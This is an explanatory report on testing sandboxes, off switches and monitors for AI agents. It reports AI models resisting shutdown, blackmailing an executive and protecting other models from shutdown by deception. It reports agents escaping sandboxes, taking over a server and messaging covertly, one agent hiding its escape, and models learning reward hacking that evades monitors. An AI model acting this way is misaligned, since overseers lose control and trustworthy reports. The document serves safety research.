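The agents found three kinds of weakness: unknown flaws in open-source software, mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, and ways for agents to communicate when they were supposed to be separate. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that these weaknesses allowed agents to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that some of the flaws were in the virtual machines, and that one of the communication channels depended on hardware the agents shared.

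One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's maintainers had fixed the bug in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An operator who installed every update would still have had the flaw. The maintainers have now released a corrected version, so the campaign helped many people besides OpenAI.

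According to The Tribune, OpenAI also said the campaign had revealed no easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. If an agent takes one of the easy routes, safety depends on somebody or something stopping it in time, which failed to happen on 20 September.

### Whether such a test carries the risk it measures

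Such a campaign gives capable agents a reason to escape, a description of their surroundings and plenty of time. If they escape the sandbox, only the outer barrier can prevent an incident. Read literally, OpenAI's statement means that some agents reached the live internet, although they may have been contacting a server the company had set up for the purpose.

The danger depends largely on whether the two barriers can fail for the same reason. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of failing against a particular group of agents. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. Safety engineers often allow for common causes by assuming that a fraction β of failures affects both barriers at once. With β = 10%, the chance that both fail is

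0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.7%,

nearly three times as high. If both sandboxes use the same virtual machine software and the agents find a flaw in it, β is close to 1, and the second sandbox adds almost nothing. The outer barrier should therefore be different in kind, for example a machine with no cable to the outside.

The records of a successful campaign are also dangerous because they contain working methods of escape. If a developer trains a later model on them, the model could learn those methods. The testers should store the records apart from any training data and limit who can read them until the repairs are finished.

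Still, most of this risk exists without the campaign. The agents in OpenAI's ordinary training and evaluations ran on infrastructure with the same flaws, and they had already found several ways out while nobody was looking for an escape. A supervised attempt on an isolated copy is very likely safer than continuing to run the system untested. It is less clearly safer than switching the system off until people have inspected it, but inspection alone would probably have missed some of the flaws the agents found.

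A campaign that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the sandbox may be sound or the agents may not have been good enough to find a way out. A model could also find a way out and fail to report it, which is another reason to rely on records from the outer barrier.

### How realistic the test has to be

Testers want conditions close to real use, because results from an artificial setting may not apply there. The open internet is the most realistic setting for a cyber test, but AISI's experience shows the risks of using it. Testers usually use an imitation of the internet instead. Engadget describes the "offline world" that OpenAI built from stored web pages, in which agents can use browsers and other tools without accessing a live site. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the real internet.

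Stored pages don't change or respond as a live service does, and a model that detects the imitation may behave differently. But testers often need less realism than they think, because they are usually asking one of two questions. To test whether a model can get out of a sandbox, they need an exact copy of the real one, but the story in the prompt hardly matters, and they can state there that this is a test. To test whether a model would try to get out unasked, they need a convincing story, but another model can simulate all the machines, as in Anthropic's experiment. The greatest danger comes from combining a convincing story, real machines and a capable model, and few questions require all three.

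A simulated exercise cannot fully show how a model treats people it believes are real, because the model may guess that they are simulated. Testers can get closer by having the model work in a real office network that they own, with staff who have agreed to take part. This costs more than testing on the open internet, but the model can harm only people who have consented.

Writing an honest prompt involves a similar trade-off. Telling a model that everything is simulated may encourage it to show its full ability, but the claim is false and dangerous if the sandbox leaks. Telling it that everything is real would often be false too, and could make it too cautious for the testers to learn much. The prompt can avoid both problems by listing what the model may do and telling it to treat anything else as real and leave it alone. That instruction is safe even if the sandbox leaks, and it doesn't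 require the testers to claim anything they haven't checked.

### A worked plan

Suppose a small testing firm wants to know whether an agent running a new model, with the model's cyber classifiers off, can escape the firm's sandbox within an eight-hour working day when told to do so. To prove it has escaped, the agent must copy a random number from a server that the firm has placed between this sandbox and an outer one. Once it has the number, the agent has no reason to go further.

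The firm lists what will be different during the test:

| Change for the test | Compensating measure |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers are off | A monitor blocks any contact with an address not on the permitted list and ends the run |
| Nobody approves the agent's commands one by one | An engineer watches throughout, and no agent runs overnight |
| The prompt asks the agent to attack the sandbox | An outer sandbox of a different design surrounds the inner one and has no internet connection |

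On the first morning, an engineer tries 60 outside addresses from within the inner sandbox. One attempt gets as far as the outer barrier, through a clock-setting service that was missing from the diagram. The engineer closes this route and repeats all 60 attempts, which now fail. The engineer also opens a route deliberately to confirm that the check can detect a leak, and it does.

The firm names one engineer who may stop the test, and a deputy. They try stopping a harmless agent and discover that a program it started keeps running after the agent has ended. Fixing this takes the afternoon. They agree to stop the test if anything other than a request for the random number reaches the outer barrier, if the monitor stops reporting for a minute, or if an agent contacts another agent.

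In the prompt, the testers name the server that holds the number and the machines the agent may attack, and they tell the agent to treat everything else as real and leave it alone. They also tell it that a report of failure is a complete answer. They plan to run one agent, then 10, then 100.

The single agent spends a day on the task and reports that it found no way out. The next day, with 10 agents running, the outer barrier records a connection to an unknown address at 11:20, and the engineer stops all 10. The agent responsible had reported nothing. According to the record, it got through a badly configured service. The firm now knows that the sandbox does not hold, and it found this out using 11 agents behind an outer barrier that worked.

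After the repair, the firm measures the isolation again and restarts with a single agent, because the earlier clean day tested the sandbox as it was before the repair. This time there are no escapes in 111 runs. By the 3/n rule, the chance of an escape per run could still be as high as about 2.7%, which would mean about 270 escapes in an evaluation of 10,000 runs. The firm can now use the inner sandbox with more confidence, but it should keep the outer one in place.

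## Testing an off switch on an agent that learns

Unlike a sandbox, which stays the same between tests unless somebody alters it, an agent that is still learning can change because of the test itself. Each stop becomes part of the experience it learns from, so a series of successful tests could teach it to avoid the off switch. The switch would then no longer work, despite its good test record.

### How a stop becomes a lesson

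In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score, or reward, over time. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in to keep it dry, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the person did not intend.

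A small example shows how such a lesson could affect an off switch. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but each step it takes multiplies that reward by 0.9. The direct path takes three steps and passes a stop button after the second, so it yields a reward of 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour that avoids the button takes five steps and yields 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. If nobody interferes, the agent takes the direct path.

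Now suppose testers press the button 70% of the time when the agent reaches it, and each press puts the agent straight back at the start. Let V be the value of the direct path to a learner that counts these overrides as part of the task. Then

V = 0.3 × 0.729 + 0.7 × 0.81 × V,

which gives V ≈ 0.505. The detour is now worth more, so the agent takes it and never comes near the button again. This happens whenever the testers press the button more than about 55% of the time. A learner that ignores the overrides still values the direct path at 0.729 and keeps using it.

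### Safe interruptibility

To get a learner to ignore overrides, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows an "interruption policy", such as walking back to the start, and its records look as though it chose to do so. Formally, if π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing an action a after a history h), the policy it actually follows is

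INT(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h).

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, and I(h) is the probability with which the agent's designers want an interruption to take effect in that situation, for example after someone presses the button. The factor θ scales this probability down at first and rises towards 1 over time.

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still becomes optimal for the original task, as though nobody would interrupt it again. Interruptions may bias the agent only temporarily. This must hold for any rule I that decides when to interrupt and any interruption policy, given a suitable schedule for θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect.

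Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount (0.9 in the example), s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. The update uses the best next action even if the testers force a different one. At the button, the best action is still to go on to the goal, so the direct path keeps its value.

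A similar method called Sarsa doesn't have the property. It replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′) for the action the agent takes next. That action may be the forced one, so the agent learns the value 0.505 and takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by changing Sarsa's update during interruptions to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The estimates then converge to the same values as if nobody had interfered.

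The proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent keeps trying every action in each of them. The last condition explains the factor θ, because an agent that always stops at the button can never find out what lies beyond it. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give, θ can be 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Designers can make the failures rarer, but the agent then explores more slowly. Few operators would want an off switch designed to fail sometimes, so they would probably let the agent explore somewhere harmless.

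Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, but no real computer could run such an agent. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily have the property. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning, so the proofs don't cover the agents people now most want to be able to stop.

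### When the stop ends the run

The result for Q-learning also depends on the agent carrying on after the override. Many off switches end the run instead. If the training program records this as the end of the task, the update has no next state or best next action to use, so the step that led to the button gets no credit for future reward. The direct path is then worth only 0.3 × 0.729 ≈ 0.219, and Q-learning takes the detour too. It does so once the stop rate exceeds 19%, compared with 55% for a Sarsa learner that the testers send back to the start.

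Testers can avoid this by treating the stop as a gap in the record. The last update then uses the agent's existing estimate of what it would have earned from that point, and the path keeps its value of 0.729. The GreaterWrong wiki article *Interruptibility* describes a similar idea, in which the learner updates as if it had received exactly what it expected.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs is also likely to introduce a bias, though it looks simpler. For instance, if operators stop an invoice agent mainly when it is about to pay a fraudster, deleting those runs removes the examples from which it would learn to be careful.

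### Agents that seek shutdown

Another possible remedy is to compensate the agent with extra reward each time it is stopped. According to Orseau and Armstrong, Armstrong proposed such compensatory rewards in 2015, and Soares and colleagues used the idea in "Corrigibility" that year to make agents indifferent to a later change in their goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) writes that Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes.

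The compensating reward for being stopped has to be exactly right. In the example, the agent at the button expects 0.9 if it continues and 0.729 if it has to start again, so the reward should be the difference, 0.171. If the reward is 0.3, the agent does better by getting itself stopped. If it can arrange a press every time, it can circle between the start and the button indefinitely. Circling is worth 0.243/0.19 ≈ 1.28, compared with 0.729 for reaching the goal. Testers would see an agent that stops perfectly and might not notice that it was provoking the stops.

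Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of this. As Thorstad explains, Thornley considers an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent it from being pressed, or leave it alone. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and presses the button itself if it prefers what would happen after one. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care in itself whether anyone has manipulated the button. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects human wishes would care about manipulation once somebody had asked it to shut down. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

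Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. In small grid worlds, the agents learned to be nearly neutral while collecting almost as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up anything it could gain by running longer, and that there is no limit to how large this loss can be.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, with an off switch just outside the inner one. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability would break out and turn itself off. An AI that can't break out does its work instead.

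Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, create other AIs to make sure it stays off, or spend years arranging the world to suit its plan. To prove the scheme safe, he needs four strong assumptions. First, for every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers must try a system in the range between the two before they build a stronger one. Third, that system must escape and press the button immediately. Fourth, people must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption is perhaps the least plausible, because a company whose AI kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox.

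An agent that values shutdown will pass any test of its off switch, so a pass doesn't show whether the switch would work on an agent that resisted. An agent that values shutdown also has a reason to misbehave if operators stop agents for misbehaving.

### What an agent may infer from a press

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent is unsure what its overseer wants and treats the overseer's decision as information. If the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 on average if the overseer knows the action's value and stops the agent only when the action is bad. The agent therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even with no reward for being stopped.

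This depends on the overseer's judgement. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 − e, and the agent does better by acting without asking when e is above 0.4. Conitzer adds that people may be tempted to keep a useful AI running even when they recognise that they should stop it.

Tests make a press of the button weaker evidence that the agent is doing something bad, because testers press it for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior. Suppose that 99% of an agent's actions are good, that its overseer stops every bad one, and that testers also stop 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 actions there will be 100 real stops and 198 test stops, so a press is about twice as likely to be a test as a real stop. An agent that weighs these odds does better to ignore the button if a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, but it should still obey if a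 bad action does a hundred times as much harm.

An agent that doesn't know about the tests would instead wrongly take all 298 stops as criticism and give up 198 kinds of harmless action, or at least do them less often. Testers can reduce this problem by marking the test stops in the training record afterwards, because a mark that the agent could see at the time would help it tell tests from emergencies.

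### Shutdown experiments on language models

Language models can resist a shutdown even if nobody has trained them with interruptions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has been testing this since 2025. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, each model got a message that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total and a highest resistance rate of 97%.

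OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to allow it, according to Thorstad. When the prompt included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

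Critics object that the original instructions were ambiguous. The researchers told the models to finish a task and then announced a shutdown that would prevent it, without saying which mattered more. Thorstad cites a Google DeepMind test in which three leading models stopped resisting once the team told them how to comply and that shutdown took priority. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them did not bring the resistance back. Thorstad also points out that the original experiment used a single harmless task, and that most of the resistance after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

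Palisade replied, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that clearer wording reduces resistance but often doesn't eliminate it, and that models will often face conflicting instructions in real use. The experiments are weak evidence that models value their own survival, because an unfinished task explains most of the results. They are better evidence that a written instruction is an unreliable off switch. In an emergency, an operator may not have time to find wording that works.

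The results of some higher-stakes experiments are harder to explain by ambiguity. *The Law of Stop* reports that when leading models in an Anthropic simulation of a company learned that an executive planned to decommission them, they blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would result in another model being shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model, using methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown. If that result holds up, a company should be careful about relying on one model to switch off another.

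### The newest models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and asked the model for its next move. The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Each model was tested on 50 recordings from each source, with six versions of the request and ten points where the recording was cut off, for a total of 63,000 tests.

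The models could also check a digital signature to see whether the stop request came from their operator, because an agent shouldn't obey every piece of text that tells it to stop. Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and in another set they hid forged stop requests in files that the agent had to read. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without signature check | Obeyed a forged request |
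|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that were best at obeying real stop requests tended to be the easiest to stop with forged ones. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could check, probably because it doubted the source and not because it was unwilling to stop. Letting operators prove their identity looks like an easy and substantial improvement for most of these models.

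On SWE-chat, the models still failed to stop in 1.4% of tests, and in about 61% of those failures the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. Some wrote that the task came first. When warned that its budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

On the two sets of programming tasks, most models that failed to stop carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a tester who looked only for refusals would miss most failures. A tester who counted every failure as resistance could also be wrong. In about 18% of the SWE-chat failures whose stated reasons the researchers classified, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which may just be a clumsy answer.

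Fable 5's 0.0% comes from 3,000 tests on only 50 tasks. If resistance depends on the task, it could still occur on up to about 6% of tasks by the 3/n rule. The low figure for Grok 4.6 doesn't show that xAI has fixed the problem seen in Grok 4, because Palisade measured whether a model got around a shutdown, while Biyani and colleagues measured how it answered a request.

They also acknowledge that a model's agreement to stop doesn't prove that its processes have ended. And a model that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would get a perfect score. Tests of an off switch should therefore check whether the operator can end the agent's processes or revoke its access from outside when it doesn't cooperate.

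### Hidden tests and evaluation awareness

Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), argue that an emergency stop leaves out the hardest part, noticing soon enough that something is wrong. They propose regular hidden tests. While the AI system keeps working, a layer of software beneath it copies it, puts the copy in a simulated world, and gives the copy a situation with a clearly right response. If the copy fails, the software shuts down both the copy and the original.

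This design avoids the learning problem because nothing that happens to the copy reaches the original. Testers could give a copy of the invoice agent a dummy bank and no password for the real one, then stop it a hundred times in the middle of a batch, and the working agent would learn nothing from it.

The test works only if the copy can't tell it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz compare the danger to Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. If the copy detects the test and behaves well, the original is allowed to keep running, and the original can presumably detect tests too. Arnold and Scheutz thought simulations could be realistic enough to prevent this, citing game engines and aircraft design. That seems optimistic for an agent with internet access, because the internet is much harder to simulate than a room or an aircraft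 wing.

Evaluation awareness can make a test greatly understate how often a model resists being stopped. Suppose a model always obeys when it recognises a test, recognises 90% of tests, and resists 3% of the stops that it believes are real. The testers will see resistance in 0.3% of tests, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. If the model recognises every test, they will see none, however often it would resist a real stop. Evaluation awareness can also exaggerate the danger, if a model thinks the shutdown is a puzzle that the testers want it to get round.

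Biyani and colleagues measured how recognisable their tests were by having two other models read each transcript and estimate the probability that it came from an evaluation. For the programming tasks, the average estimate was already above 0.9 before the stop request. For the SWE-chat conversations, it rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when the models saw the request and the reply. The same models gave transcripts of genuine use an average of 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to them as real work.

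This is encouraging, but the readers were older models than most of those under test, and a stronger model may detect more. A stop request also looks suspicious in itself, as the jump from 0.43 to 0.79 shows. Placing the request near the end of the conversation helped a little, with an average of 0.74 compared with 0.85 near the beginning.

Training a model on the shutdown tests it fails might teach it to recognise the tests instead of to stop. Developers face the same problem when they train a model against a monitor. It is safer to keep some tests out of training and to write new ones from recent work, which is fairly easy with recorded conversations.

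### Whether tests teach today's models to resist

The mathematical results apply to particular learning methods under stated conditions. They prove that interruptions can bias a learner and that the bias disappears for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa. The experiments on language models measure how often a finished model resists a stop in an artificial setting. None of them involved training a model with repeated stops and checking whether its behaviour had changed. The idea that testing an off switch makes today's language models harder to stop is therefore a conjecture, though a plausible one if the stops take place during reinforcement learning and reduce the model's reward.

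A developer could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, interrupting only one copy, at random, and recording each interruption as the end of the task. The developer would then run the same shutdown tests on both copies, using tasks that neither had seen. If 1% of stops fail with the uninterrupted copy and 2% with the interrupted copy, the developer would need about 2,300 independent tests of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

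Until somebody does this, testers can still take simple precautions. They can stop a copy whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, and keep records of the test out of later training. If they have to test an agent during training, they can record each stop as a gap or return the model to an earlier checkpoint afterwards. They should also check any notes the agent keeps between runs. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in 2026, and an agent could pass on a warning about a stop button the same way, without any change to its weights.

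## Testing monitors and alarms

A monitor can become less useful the more people use it. If training lowers a model's reward whenever the monitor flags its behavior, the model may learn to misbehave without being flagged. People who respond to many needless alarms may stop taking them seriously. Testing the monitor's software alone would miss both problems, because the software still runs as before.

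### Models that train against a monitor

The concern about training goes back to an OpenAI study, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025). A monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and training reduced the model's reward when the monitor flagged this reasoning as suspicious. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result as showing that such a penalty can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than it removes the cheating.

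The rewards in a later experiment show why. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on programming problems that it could cheat on. Passing the tests earned 3, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and an answer that the monitor flagged lost 3. Let d be the detection rate, the share of cheating answers that the monitor flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of honest answers that it flags. Cheating always passes the tests, so it earns 3.5 − 3d on average. The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns

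0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 3f = 1.55 − 3f.

Honesty therefore earns more reward than cheating only if d − f is more than 0.65. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating (d = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers (f = 0.1) meets this condition, since cheating earns 0.8 and honesty earns 1.25. But if the model finds a form of cheating that the monitor catches only 70% of the time, cheating earns 1.4, which is more than honesty earns.

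When Wong and colleagues trained models with an ordinary monitor and a penalty, the model still ended up cheating in most runs. They also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to learn. The simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

A monitor's accuracy before it was used in training poorly predicted how accurate it would remain. Four language models did about equally well as judges in a preliminary test, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during training. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the less capable Qwen3 235B. In three runs where Qwen3's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second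 monitor may therefore be a less independent check on the first than it appears.

Stronger penalties prevented more cheating but also gave the model more reason to learn evasion. Under the harshest set-up, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, while the weakest penalties did not reduce cheating at all. Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor, from every run on the hardest set to 60% of runs on the easiest. These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

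To find out what a developer would see on the monitor, Zhou and Tao trained another fairly small model against three monitors that had all passed the same preliminary check. With two of the monitors, the typical reading at the end of training was zero in all six runs. But the model was cheating on 9% to 16% of its answers in three of those runs, and on 88% to 94% in the other three. Only a separate set of tests, not used in the reward, distinguished the two groups.

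The third monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had a hidden fault because the researchers had validated it at one point in the model's output but read it at another during training. Its readings were near zero from the first step, even as the model came to cheat on at least 95% of its answers. Three runs per monitor are too few to rank the monitors, but they show that a model can be cheating when a monitor reads near zero.

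### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

The usual remedy is to let the monitor read everything but exclude its results from the training reward. The monitor can still alert staff, and training no longer favours behaviour the monitor misses over behaviour it catches.

Monitors that can also stop a run need some care. In August 2026, Anthropic installed a classifier in its evaluations that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, but says it modified that one to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Without such a change, ending the task could act as a penalty. One solution, as with an off switch, is to record the stop as missing data.

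As a compromise, Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training without penalising them. When probes did the flagging, the model no longer showed any measurable sign of learning to lower the probe's score. But it still learned some kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start, because answers that cheated in these ways stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Dropping answers flagged by language models brought no benefit.

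Developers can also create this pressure unintentionally by discarding every version of a model that sets off the monitor and releasing the first one that doesn't. That version may behave well, or it may misbehave in ways the monitor misses. This selection has a much weaker effect than a training penalty, because developers choose among a handful of versions, while training makes a very large number of small adjustments.

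The separation can also fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that first error. Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations and has since added technical protections. The exposure does not prove that the models learned to hide anything, because the reward may not have depended much on what they wrote in their chains of thought.

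A developer can run a proof test for this kind of leak by changing only the reasoning in a recorded run and scoring it again. If the score changes, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

When developers keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward, training continues to reward the cheating that the monitor reports until somebody fixes the task. Sometimes developers also have to undo what the model has learned. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from a version saved before the behaviour appeared.

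### Alarms that people explain away

On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about something scanning the company's research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

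The monitor had worked, raising the alert only a day after the agents took administrator control of the server. The responders traced the activity to the right source but drew the wrong conclusion. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so learning that the activity came from one may have seemed to explain the alert. But these agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not their target.

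OpenAI's staff may have been suffering from alarm fatigue, the habit of discounting alarms after many false ones, but this is partly guesswork. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Showing that they had alarm fatigue would require a record of the alerts they had handled before. They did investigate, which people with severe alarm fatigue often don't.

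The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. This time the responders found an unauthorised user and altered settings, and recognised that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They correctly treated the problem as a compromised server, and fixed the server. The leaders handling the incident still didn't know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

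If the June alert had stayed open, or if a second alert involving the same server had automatically reopened it, the leaders would have had both pieces of information. Either change would be easy to make, and neither depends on anyone having better judgement.

Anthropic found a similar problem in how it reviews training environments. Automated monitors flag tasks that a model can cheat on, and a person decides what to do about each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers were under pressure because by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The reviewers faced the same kind of decision as someone responding to an alarm about an escaping agent, but a wrong dismissal did its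 harm slowly because the flags concerned faulty tasks.

### Why most alarms are false

Even careful staff will struggle if nearly every alarm they see is false, and this is the normal situation when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose the invoice agent makes 100,000 payments a month and 20 of them go to fraudsters. Its monitor flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the good ones, so it raises 18 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. If b is the share of payments that are fraudulent, the share of alarms that are real is

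bd / (bd + (1 − b)f) = 18 / 2,018 ≈ 0.9%.

A clerk who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time and would let every fraud through.

| Change to the monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.2% | 18 | 200 | 8.3% |
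| Second check on every alarm | 16 | 40 | 29% |

What the clerk sees depends heavily on the false alarm rate and barely on the detection rate. The second check in the last row passes on 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. It makes an alarm about thirty times as credible but misses about two frauds a month. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which may not be true, given the results with the four judges.

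OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's current monitor, which works in stages. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the whole sequence of actions.

With a lower threshold, a monitor catches more but also raises more false alarms. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports the same trade-off for an extra training reward connected with monitorability, which reduced missed cases and increased false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting many false alarms when a monitor is part of training. This is reasonable in training, where a false alarm slightly reduces the model's reward and takes up nobody's time, but it would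 be bad advice for the clerk.

### Testing with planted cases

The direct way to measure a monitor's detection rate is to plant cases it should catch and count how many it catches. For the invoice agent, these might be recordings of payments to invented fraudsters. Recordings can't harm anyone, and they avoid the problem of evaluation awareness because the recorded behavior is fixed before the test runs.

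Testers should plant failed attempts as well as successful ones. An operator would want to know about an agent that tries to leave a sandbox and fails, since the next agent may succeed. *hacktrace* (2026) compares monitors by the probability that they rank a bad case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors trained on successful cheating scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on further successes, but between 0.13 and 0.65 on attempts. Monitors trained on the cheating behaviour itself scored at least 0.96 on attempts. The successful examples were also a narrow sample, as 80% of them came from three problems.

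The planted cases should also come from more than one model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, monitoring without access to the reasoning, caught 86% of one model's cheating on a set of programming tasks but only 61% of the cheating by another group of models. The threshold was the same for both, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Someone who had tested the monitor only on the first model would have expected it to miss about one in seven cases from the second group, but it missed about two in five.

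These tests need many cases. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. False-alarm rates are even harder to measure because the rates that matter are so small. The 2% threshold for Haiku was based on 187 harmless runs, so about four of them determined it. To be reasonably sure that a false-alarm rate is below 0.02%, a tester would need about 15,000 harmless cases with no alarms.

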